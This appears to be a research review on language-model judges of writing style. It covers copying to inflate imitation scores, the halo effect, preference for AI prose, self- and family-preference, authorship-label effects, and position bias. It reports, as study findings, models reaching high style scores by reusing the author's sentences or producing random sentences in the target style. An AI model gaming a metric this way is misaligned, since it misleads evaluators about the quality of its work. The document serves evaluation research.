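Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a date in the text showed it was written before language models existed. When it used this argument about human texts that an AI had rewritten or polished, its accuracy on who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%. But the date apparently did not decide its verdicts. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, no more than four verdicts on the prose changed, about as many as when they ran the same prompt again. Changing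 a suspected clue is therefore a better test of its influence than reading the judge's reasons. To test the influence of topic, researchers can replace names, places and subject words while leaving the sentences otherwise intact.

Copied phrases are a harder problem, because an author's own sentences are in the author's style. In the impersonation study by Gupta and Ishihara, each of six models received three product reviews by one person and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. By embedding distance, 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's reviews were close enough to pass as the target author's. Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 2.5%, and three models had none.

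The researchers then looked for repeated sentences. Gemini's reviews contained 743 exact matches with the reviews it had read, and 690 even when the prompt forbade copying. The human authors' reviews had only 58 exact matches with each other, although that comparison covered more pairs of reviews. Gemini also made near copies, such as replacing "fitbit" with "the developers" in one author's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". Gupta and Ishihara conclude that Gemini's lead came mostly from reusing sentences rather than imitating style.

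They scored the reviews with an embedding, so their result doesn't show whether a model judge or a reader would have been fooled. But Tran and colleagues found the same problem with a different model and three different embeddings. When they told Llama-3.2-3B to imitate a Reddit user, it got the highest style scores of any method by copying from the user's posts. Its output had an overlap score of 0.59 with those posts, compared with 0.04 for the researchers' own system. Jangra and colleagues mention a cruder trick from earlier research, raising a system's style score by having it produce random sentences in the target style.

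A human reader might treat copying differently than an automatic measure does. A reader who sees the reference texts beside the candidate may recognise a copied sentence and give it no credit, but one who knows the author's writing only in general may find the same sentence authentic.

Researchers can check for copying by measuring how much wording a candidate shares with the texts the system saw, then comparing this with how much the author's genuine texts share with each other. Some overlap is normal, because people have favourite phrases. GPT 5.2's reviews had only two or three exact matches under each prompt, so they may have lacked some of a real author's usual repetition.

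Another precaution is to judge candidates against reference texts that the imitating system never saw. Gupta and Ishihara had six reviews by each author and gave the models three at a time, so they could have measured each imitation's distance from the other three. This would remove the credit for matching the exact words of the sample. Copying would still help somewhat, because a lifted sentence keeps the author's rhythm and vocabulary, so they would also need to check for overlap.

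### Quality mistaken for similarity

A reader may choose candidate B because it is funnier and better written than A. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues showed that human raters do mix up quality and stylistic similarity, and model judges can too.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, encountered a related problem, the *halo effect*, in which the judgment of one quality influences the judgment of others. They first had a model judge score each story on 11 qualities in a single response. The scores rose and fell together so closely that the researchers could not use them to tell a fluent but derivative story from a rough but original one. They therefore used a separate call for each quality. This stops one score from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the whole text each time, so a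 fluent style can affect the scores for other qualities.

The risk is greatest when the author writes untidily. In an example from Tran and colleagues, their system rewrote a comment about football for a Reddit user who leaves out apostrophes and writes "lol". The result misspelled Rooney as "roonee" and ended "no u r soooo wrong lol". The published extract from the user's posts contains no "u r" and no misspelled names, so the system had exaggerated the style. It had also lost the point of the original comment. A judge who values correct English would mark the result down for its errors rather than for its poor match to the user's style, while one who treats sloppiness as a sign of authenticity could be too generous.

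Testing whether a model judge mistakes quality for stylistic similarity requires pairs in which the better-written text is less faithful to the author's style. A researcher could take a clumsy but typical passage by the author and have a human editor polish it. The judge would then read other texts by the author and choose which version is closer in style. Both versions say the same thing, so the judge can't use topic to choose between them. If it regularly chooses the polished version, it is rewarding quality.

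### A preference for AI prose

A model judge may also reward features common in AI writing, whatever the target author's style. The best evidence for this comes from a study of creativity, in which Tutone and colleagues compared human and model ratings of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by AI.

They drew the human stories at random from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to story ideas. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote 20 AI stories each, of 200 to 500 words, from a different set of ideas in the same collection. The human raters were 115 volunteers, from professors and students to people with no academic connection. They gave 441 ratings, or about 2.2 per story. There was only one model judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which rated every story three times on each quality.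 Neither the volunteers nor the judge knew whether a person or an AI had written a story. All scores ran from 1 to 5:

| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Model judge, human stories | Model judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
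| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People's ratings differed significantly on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the AI stories. The model judge, Llama, rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11. It gave every AI story full marks on six qualities, so it could not rank the AI stories against each other on those. Tutone and colleagues call the judge's preference self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it is better described as a preference for AI prose in general.

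People's ratings differed less from the judge's than the count of significant results suggests. People also gave the AI stories slightly higher averages on ten of the 11 qualities. For overall creativity, the AI stories scored 0.11 points higher than the human stories in people's ratings and 0.10 higher in the judge's. Only the judge's gap was significant, because its scores hardly varied while people's varied a great deal. With so few ratings per story, the true gap in people's ratings could be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.36.

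On most other qualities, however, the judge's gap was much larger. For novelty, it was 0.70 points, compared with 0.15 for people. For surprise, people tended to favour the human stories, while the judge tended to favour the AI ones. The maximum score of 5 may also hide part of the judge's preference for AI stories.

Translation may have made the two sets of stories seem more alike to people. Most of the volunteers (91%) were native Italian speakers, and they could read each story in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose Italian read them in an AI's wording. That would make it harder for people to notice or value a human style.

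The judge also seems to have scored creativity on a different basis. People's creativity scores correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration (richness of detail) and had no correlation with its own scores for surprise. It also tended to give lower originality and novelty scores to stories whose wording was harder for the language model to predict. AI prose tends to be predictable to language models, which is one possible explanation for the preference.

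The judge's rankings also matched people's poorly among the human stories alone. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Noise in the human ratings would lower all three figures, but it can't explain why agreement was so much higher on elaboration than on surprise.

The study measured creativity, not similarity to an author. It suggests that a judge of this kind could rate a smooth imitation above a rougher but more faithful one, but doesn't show that this happens. Llama 3.3 also dates from 2024, and newer models are far better at recognising AI prose. Desai and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Carbon mistook only one of 9,687 human documents for AI writing.

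A judge that recognises AI prose doesn't necessarily favour it, and might mark an imitation down when asked whether a particular person wrote the text. Some models also mistake human texts for AI and AI texts for human. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of German chat messages, news articles and textbook summaries, several models tended to do this when asked directly who had written a text, even though the models' internal activity contained the information needed to tell the two apart.

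Judges can differ in the same way on English texts. In Chakravorty's experiment, ChatGPT gave the scientist's own paragraphs an average AI rating of 1.50 and freely generated AI paragraphs 9.25. Mistral gave them 7.67 and 6.00, so it rated the human paragraphs as more AI-like. Each average covers only six to eight ratings, but the difference suggests that a preference found in one judge may not exist in another.

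A researcher can measure the preference directly by giving the judge several texts by an author, then asking it to choose between another genuine paragraph and an AI paraphrase of that paragraph. Chakravorty's training data has the right form, with 487 paragraphs and paraphrases of each by three models. Comparing the results with those for the human editor's versions would help to show whether the judge prefers AI prose in particular or good writing in general. If it chooses the AI paraphrases over the genuine paragraphs but doesn't choose the human editor's versions, the preference is probably for AI prose.

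### When people and a model preferred the same system

People and a model judge did favour the same system in the study by Tran and colleagues, where the task was to rewrite one person's text in another's style. Their system, A3S, has a small language model rewrite a sample of the target author's writing with, for example, the opposite tone or perspective. It then computes how the model's internal activity differs between the sample and these rewrites, and uses the difference to shift the activity towards the pattern for the sample while the model writes. The study compared A3S with TinyStyler, a small model trained to write in a style specified by an embedding.

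| Judge and texts | Prefers A3S | Tie | Prefers TinyStyler |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Reddit posts (210 verdicts on 70 pairs) | 54.3% | 11.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4.1, Reddit posts (3,600 pairs) | 66.7% | 6.4% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4.1, tweets (1,496 pairs) | 79.5% | 1.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4.1, longer texts (100 pairs) | 92.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

Excluding ties, A3S won 61.6% of people's verdicts on the Reddit posts and 71.2% of GPT-4.1's, although the two answered different questions. People judged which candidate best matched the target's writing style, while GPT-4.1 judged which one the same author was more likely to have written.

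Several features of the comparison made agreement easier than in the creativity study. Language models wrote both candidates, so a general preference for AI prose gave neither system an obvious advantage. Both systems copied little from the target author. People also answered a separate question about how well each candidate preserved the original meaning, so they could record complaints about content there rather than in their style judgments.

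TinyStyler also made conspicuous errors in length. Its Reddit posts averaged 4.4 times the length of the originals, while its versions of longer texts were only about a third as long as the originals. A judge could prefer A3S for avoiding these errors without being sensitive to finer points of style. The errors may have affected people's verdicts less than GPT-4.1's, because the researchers gave people the pairs with the shortest texts to reduce how much they had to read. That selection would tend to exclude TinyStyler's most overlong output, which may be one reason people's preference for A3S was weaker.

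Above all, agreement about which system is better is a low bar. Suppose that people and GPT-4.1 choose A3S at the rates above, but that their choices on individual pairs are unrelated. They would still prefer the same system overall, yet they would match on only

0.616 × 0.712 + 0.384 × 0.288 ≈ 0.55

or 55% of pairs. Tran and colleagues report only the overall preferences. Since GPT-4.1 judged the full set of Reddit pairs, its verdicts on the 70 pairs that people saw should already exist, and comparing the two sets pair by pair would show whether people and the model were responding to the same texts.

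## Self-preference and the effect of authorship labels

A company that builds a writing assistant on a language model may use the same model to judge the results. This creates a risk of *self-preference*, a model judge's tendency to favour text from its own model beyond what the text merits. In pairwise comparisons it can be measured as

self-preference = win rate the judge gives its own model − win rate a trusted reference gives the same texts

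Suppose a language model judges pairs of imitations, one its own and one a rival's, and picks its own in 60% of pairs. If human raters pick that model's imitations in 52% of the same pairs, the self-preference is 8 percentage points. Measuring from 50% instead would give 10 points, but would assume that the two models' imitations are equally good. If the human raters had picked the model's imitations in 65% of pairs, the judge would have underrated them by 5 points.

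A model's raw preference for its own answers may therefore be deserved. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models judge each other's answers to general requests, and used the majority verdict of three unrelated models as the reference. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of comparisons, but the majority verdict favored them in 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) used reading-comprehension questions with known answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73% against other models when the true figure was 66%, a self-preference of 7 points.

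### Errors in the reference

When the candidates are imitations, the reference has to come from other judges, who also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues checked their three-model reference against human judgments on 100 pairs. The two win rates were close, at 66% and 63%, but the verdicts matched on only 74% of the pairs. A 3-point difference on 100 pairs could easily be due to chance, yet it is as large as some of the biases the reference was meant to detect.

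Human raters can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose a model's imitations really are closer to the author's style in 70% of pairs, and general readers find the right answer 66% of the time, as estimated earlier from a kappa of 0.10. They would pick the model's imitations in

0.70 × 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.34 ≈ 0.56

or 56% of pairs. A perfect judge would pick them in 70%, and would appear to have a self-preference of 14 points. Random errors pull the raters' win rate towards 50%, so they make a strong model look self-preferring and a weak one look modest. Using the majority verdict of several raters per pair reduces the problem.

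The same difficulty affects a widely cited result in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024). The study used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other answer. The paper defines bias as the difference between these rates. GPT-4's was 0.52, the highest of the eight models tested.

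The bias in the same data is small by the win-rate definition. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 87.6% of the 2,238 pairs and GPT-4 preferred it in 89.9%, a gap of 2.3 points. Even a perfect judge could get a high bias score on the other measure. If GPT-4's answer had really been better in 95% of pairs, and people had judged each pair correctly 90% of the time, most of their votes against GPT-4 would have been mistakes. A perfect judge would have disagreed with those mistaken votes and received a bias score of 0.67.

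### Self-preference or poor judgement

A judge can also choose its own worse answer because it can't tell which answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this in cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. It replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question that was also worse than the rival's. If the judge chooses the replacement as often as it chose its own answer, it is making ordinary mistakes.

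They applied the method to four earlier experiments and attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. About half of the results lost statistical significance. Their figures for Qwen2.5 judges, based on answers that Chen and colleagues had released, show why the correction matters. The third column follows from the other two:

| Judge | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Difference |
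|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

Larger models show more self-preference once the stand-ins account for guessing. Chen and colleagues had concluded that larger models are less biased, with a self-preference of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. But Qwen2.5-0.5B was evidently guessing. Its answers were seldom better than those of Llama-3.1-70B, so picking at random gave it far more wins than the reference did.

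The stand-ins are an imperfect control because Roytburg and colleagues matched them on whether they lost to the rival's answer, not on how badly they lost. A large model's losing answers may be nearly as good as the rival's, while a weaker model's are obviously worse. That would make the large model look self-preferring even if it judged fairly.

Other evidence suggests that a more capable judge isn't necessarily less biased. Mahbub and Feng found that the three largest of their five models had the most trouble judging their own wrong answers to be wrong. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. The more capable models did not generally show less self-preference, and some showed more. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025)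 also reports stronger self-preference in stronger models, but finds that much of it was for answers that really were better.

That study also found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this effect after adding stand-ins. Reasoning may mainly make judges more accurate, which would reduce the apparent bias without changing any real preference for their own text.

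### Recognition, familiarity and style

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the self-preference that remains: a judge may recognise its own text, find it more predictable, or respond to features of its style.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed pairs of news article summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. One summary in each pair was the judge's own. In one test the judge had to say which summary was better, and in another which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and 500 training examples raised both models' accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

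This supports the idea that recognition causes preference, but the training taught each model to answer with the label of its own summary. That habit could carry over to a different question about the same kind of pair, even if recognition didn't cause the preference. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, and found that these models followed the same trend. They acknowledge that a correlation can't prove the cause.

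Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity instead. They measured it with *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ) ]

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the text's *i*-th token given the previous ones, and n is the number of tokens. If the model assigns every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2.

A model can usually predict its own text easily. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges for which they could measure perplexity favoured the more predictable answer, several of them more strongly than people did. For four of the six models from the original data, the preference was about the same whether or not the judge had written the answer. On this account, a judge favours its own text because that text is predictable, and it might favour AI prose in general for the same reason.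 But the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score.

Style is a third possible explanation. It overlaps with the other two, since a model's habits of wording make its text both recognisable and predictable. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in one style, such as a humorous or an "attractive" one. With the attractive style, the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. Rewriting may also have made the answers harder to tell apart, which would bring the judge's and the reference's win rates closer to 50% and so shrink the gap between the two rates.

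Mahbub and Feng made a much smaller change, replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and were less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. The same edits had much less effect when the judge compared two other models' answers, so a loss of quality can't explain the result.

Mahbub and Feng expected to reduce self-preference further by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Instead, both recognition and self-preference increased. They suggest that, when the styles no longer differed, judges chose the answer whose content they agreed with. This may matter less for imitations, because two drafts of the same email usually make the same points.

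### Preference for related models

A judge may also favour models from the same developer and series, a bias known as *family preference*. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured it with judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. For each of 194 requests, judges from every family compared the answers from each pair of families, in both orders. No model judged its own answers.

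The obvious method is to ask whether a judge gives its own family more wins than it gives the others. This mixes preference with quality, as two of the families show:

| Candidate family | Win rate from its own family's judge | Average win rate from the other judges | Family preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 points more than the other judges did. Qwen looks biased and Yi looks fair because Qwen's answers were better. Across the four families, the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. Part of it comes from the other judges favouring their own families over the one being judged. Measured against the average of all four judges, the preference is three-quarters as large, or about 5 points.

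The result held when Awuni and colleagues accounted for the answers' length, their estimated quality and, for a subset, human raters' verdicts. Familiarity seems to explain much of the result. Judges found answers from their own family about twice as predictable per token, and adding this predictability to the statistical model reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. Awuni and colleagues present this as a description of the data, not proof that familiarity is the cause.

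Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored simulated conversations in which AI agents handled customer complaints. Each judge favored its own model family most. This preference was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and weakest for GPT-5. Quality alone can't explain this, because at most one of the four families can have been the best.

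Some judges underrate themselves. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models judge each other and converted the verdicts to Elo ratings. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the other judges did, while GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. These are percentages of a rating, so they can't be compared with percentage points of win rate. Because self-preference varies this much between judges, researchers can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every judge.

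### Self-preference in judging imitations

No published study appears to have measured self-preference directly in judgements of stylistic similarity. The research above concerns the quality or correctness of answers, and there are reasons to expect either a smaller or a larger effect when judges compare styles.

Reference texts give the judge an outside standard, so it has less room to fall back on its own writing habits when comparing sentence length and punctuation with five genuine emails than when choosing the better answer. If the task is to identify which text a particular person wrote, a judge that recognises one candidate as its own has a good reason to reject it, so recognition might even count against the judge's own model.

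But imitations keep traces of the model that wrote them. The classifier that Gupta and Ishihara trained usually identified which of six models had written an imitated review. Cho and colleagues found similar traces in imitations of students by GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o used more formal phrases, such as "crucial to" and "implications of", while Claude, like the students, used "believe" and "feel that" more often. A GPT-4o judge might be more familiar with GPT-4o's phrases and penalize them less.

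In fact, their GPT-4o judge scored Claude's imitations well above GPT-4o's. The table shows how often the judge preferred each model's imitation to the author's own text:

| Imitating model and method | Student writing | News |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, samples in the prompt | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, samples in the prompt | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 54.5% | 57.0% |

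Any self-preference was therefore too weak to put GPT-4o first. The result doesn't rule out self-preference, because there were no trusted judgments of the same imitations for comparison. If careful human readers had preferred GPT-4o's TICL imitations of students to the real texts in only 21% of pairs, the judge's 31% would include 10 points of self-preference. If they had preferred them in 40%, the judge would have underrated its own model's imitations.

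The study used only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as model judges, and both belong to the same family. Adding Claude as a judge would have allowed the comparison that Awuni and colleagues used. For example, if GPT-4o's imitations won 31% of comparisons with GPT-4o as judge and 25% with Claude as judge, the 6-point gap would be evidence that at least one judge was biased. The researchers would still need human readers or a judge from a third family to tell which one.

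Self-preference matters less when both candidates come from the same model, as when a developer compares two versions of a prompt, because the judge's preference for its own model then applies to both. A judge that rewards predictable text could still distort the result, because it will favour a candidate close to the model's usual prose over a better imitation that captures more of the author's odd habits. Researchers could check for this by testing whether the judge's choices follow perplexity more closely than human readers' choices do.

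### What happens when judges see who wrote a text

In the experiments described so far, judges generally did not know who had written each text. Telling them can have a much larger effect. Haverals and Martin (2026) tested this in *The Human-Authorship Halo* using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. They took 30 of the exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney monologue and a science fiction version. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each from the book's plain opening account and a short instruction.

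In the first experiment, 556 people and 13 language models saw the two versions of an exercise and chose the one that better matched the named style. Each person judged five styles under one of three conditions: no labels, correct labels, or swapped labels that presented GPT-4's text as Queneau's and Queneau's as GPT-4's. In a second experiment, 14 models judged Queneau's texts against texts by all 14 models.

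| Labels shown | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing text by any of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Swapped minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points | 25.8 points |

Without labels, the models chose the two versions about equally often. With labels, both people and models shifted towards whichever text they thought a person had written, and the shift was 2.5 times as large for the models. All 13 models shifted more than people did on average.

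Naming Queneau might have given the human label extra prestige. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with labels that credited one text to "an award-winning AI" and the other simply to a human, and then with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The models still favoured the supposedly human text by similar margins. The gap between people and models is harder to interpret, because some people may have paid little attention to the labels, whereas a language model processes every word of its prompt.

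The models also had strong preferences about particular texts, even though their average was near 50%. They chose GPT-4's science fiction version 79% of the time without labels, 46% with correct labels, and 85% when it was labeled as Queneau's.

One exercise, the *lipogram*, forbids the letter "e", so the judges could check the answer by counting. Wright's version follows the rule, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time with correct labels and 64% with swapped labels, while people's choice of it fell from 39% to 18%. Each percentage is based on only 31 to 38 judgements, but the models made clear errors, such as praising GPT-4's version for leaving out the letter "e".

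The models' explanations changed along with their choices. With correct labels, they praised Wright's heavy phonetic spelling of Cockney as a commitment to the accent. When the label attributed the same text to an AI, one model called it "nearly incomprehensible". Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which one model judged the same two texts under correct and swapped labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of them. The models often moved arguments about vocabulary, rules and genre from one text to the other, but did this with arguments about clarity in only 9% of the pairs where both explanations used them. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so the explanations are justifications rather than records of how the models chose.

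The task was to match a named style, such as "Cockney", without any reference texts. Samples of an author's writing might make a judge less dependent on the label. Even so, a shift of 25 or 30 points would be larger than most differences between imitation systems, so judges comparing a person's writing with an AI imitation should never be told which is which.

### Reconciling the two preferences

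Models favour their own text but mark down text with an AI label. Both findings can hold because the experiments tested different things. Studies of self-preference hide the author and measure how the text affects the judge, while Haverals and Martin kept the text the same and changed what the judge believed about its author. A judge could favour its own model's phrasing when it sees no label and still penalise the same phrasing when a label says an AI wrote it.

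*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers both effects in one set of experiments. Each of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, repeatedly chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, without writing any prose. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

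Without labels, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average than the others'. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges whose scores varied too little to separate good selections from bad. They found an average self-preference of 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06).

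The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, regardless of who had made the selection. For six of the ten judges, the "own" label raised ratings above the unlabelled level and the "other" label lowered them. In a further test with 90 research proposals, the "own" label again raised overall ratings but lowered those for feasibility, so its effect can depend on what judges are asked to rate.

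The absence of self-preference without labels doesn't carry over to imitations, which are judged on their wording. Every selection in the experiment used the same pre-written sentences, which removed the wording that a judge might recognise or find familiar. The experiment does show that a label can create a preference by itself. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier seen hints of this when they swapped the labels on news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own on one of two collections of articles, but Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

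This may explain part of the penalty that Haverals and Martin found. Their correct label attributed the text to GPT-4, which was a different model from nearly all of the judges. The judges may have been marking down text by another model as well as favouring text by a person. To separate these effects, researchers could show the same text with the labels "written by you", "written by another language model" and "written by a person". If the judge rates the first as highly as the third, its penalty applies to other models' writing, not to AI writing in general.

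Naming a particular model in the label can make self-preference harder to identify. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges from three companies tended to score text higher when it was labelled as Claude's and lower when it was labelled as Gemini's. Claude therefore appeared to prefer itself and Gemini appeared to dislike itself, but both may have been responding to the names' reputations.

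### Remedies

The label effect is easier to prevent than self-preference. Researchers can remove names, signatures and file names that identify the author, and give the candidates neutral labels such as A and B. They should do the same for human raters. Prompts that ask an assistant to check its own drafts need similar care, because calling one candidate "your draft" and the other "the user's draft" also labels them by author.

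Hiding labels doesn't stop a judge from responding to familiar wording. One solution is to use a judge from a model family that wrote none of the candidates. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends this but warns that some bias may remain, because different companies train their models on overlapping data. Using a separate family also doesn't remove the judge's general preference for AI prose, which matters when a human wrote one of the candidates.

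If every strong judge belongs to a family under test, a panel of judges from several families can reduce the effect of family preference. If one judge in a panel of three is related to system A and none to system B, a family preference of 6.7 points would add about 2.2 points to A's average win rate. If the panel also has a judge related to B, the two preferences partly cancel. Reporting each judge's win rates separately lets readers see whether the result depends on one judge.

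Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the panel's consensus. On 100 new requests, the judges' ratings of themselves differed from the other judges' ratings by −21% to +56% before the adjustment and by −15% to +4% after it. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But the consensus keeps any bias that most of the judges share, and the adjustment can make an unusually accurate judge less accurate.

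Changing the prompt helps less. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by asking judges to compare answers on several separate qualities instead of making one overall choice. If this worked equally well for style, a self-preference of 8 points would fall to about 5.5. A judge of stylistic similarity could give separate verdicts on sentence structure, punctuation and diction, though nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces self-preference.

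Rewriting the candidates worked for Chen and colleagues, but it doesn't suit judgments of stylistic similarity, because putting two imitations into a common style would remove the differences the judge is supposed to assess. Even replacing a couple of words with synonyms could spoil a short email, where one characteristic word may be the best evidence of who wrote it.

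## Position, length and rating-scale effects

Neutral labels such as A and B hide who wrote each candidate, but one candidate still has to come first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found strong position effects in all the model judges it tested, most of which favoured the first answer. Order has little effect on some recent judges but determines the choices of others on most pairs.

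### The swap test

To detect a position effect, researchers have the judge compare each pair of texts twice, swapping their order the second time. The verdict is consistent if the judge chooses the same text both times. If it chooses whichever text comes second in each comparison, its verdict followed the position.

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two measures based on this test. *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same text in both orders. *Preference fairness* is the extent to which its choices favour one position. Both matter, because a judge that changes its pick on 20% of pairs when the order is swapped may choose whichever text comes first in half of those pairs and whichever comes second in the other half, which adds noise but gives neither position an advantage.

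Some reversals are due to indecision. If a judge ignores position and picks a given text with probability *p* each time, it will contradict itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Awuni and colleagues found a higher rate among four open models from 2024, which reversed themselves on 55.4% of 4,656 comparisons of answers to general requests. One of them, Gemma 2, did so on 78.8%. The four models chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. Consistent verdicts favour each position equally often, so nearly all of the reversals must have favoured the first answer.

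### Why the effect grows when candidates are close

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a standard model of paired comparisons with an added term for order:

log-odds of choosing the first text = (score of first − score of second) + b

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and *b* is the judge's position bias, which is positive if the judge favours the first text.

The same position bias changes fewer verdicts when one imitation is clearly closer to the author's style. Suppose *b* is −0.85. If two imitations are equally close, each wins 30% of the time when shown first and 70% when shown second, a difference of 40 percentage points. If one imitation's score is 3 units higher, it wins 90% of the time when shown first and 98% when shown second, a difference of 8 points.

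Evidence from other tasks fits this account. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites research showing that position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. Two imitations of one author are usually close in quality, especially when the same model wrote both.

### What a position effect does to a win rate

Imagine a judge that has a real preference on 40% of pairs. On the other 60% it can't tell which text is closer to the author, and picks the second text 70% of the time. If its real preferences are evenly split between two systems, a system that always comes second wins

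0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.62

or 62% of comparisons, although the systems are equal. The table also shows what happens when the judge prefers one system on 60% of the pairs it can decide.

| Order | Win rate of an equal system | Win rate of the better system |
|---|---|---|
| Always second | 62% | 66% |
| Always first | 38% | 42% |
| Random | 50% | 54% |

A fixed order can make the better system lose. Random order prevents this, but it splits the undecided pairs evenly, so the 60–40 preference appears as only 54%.

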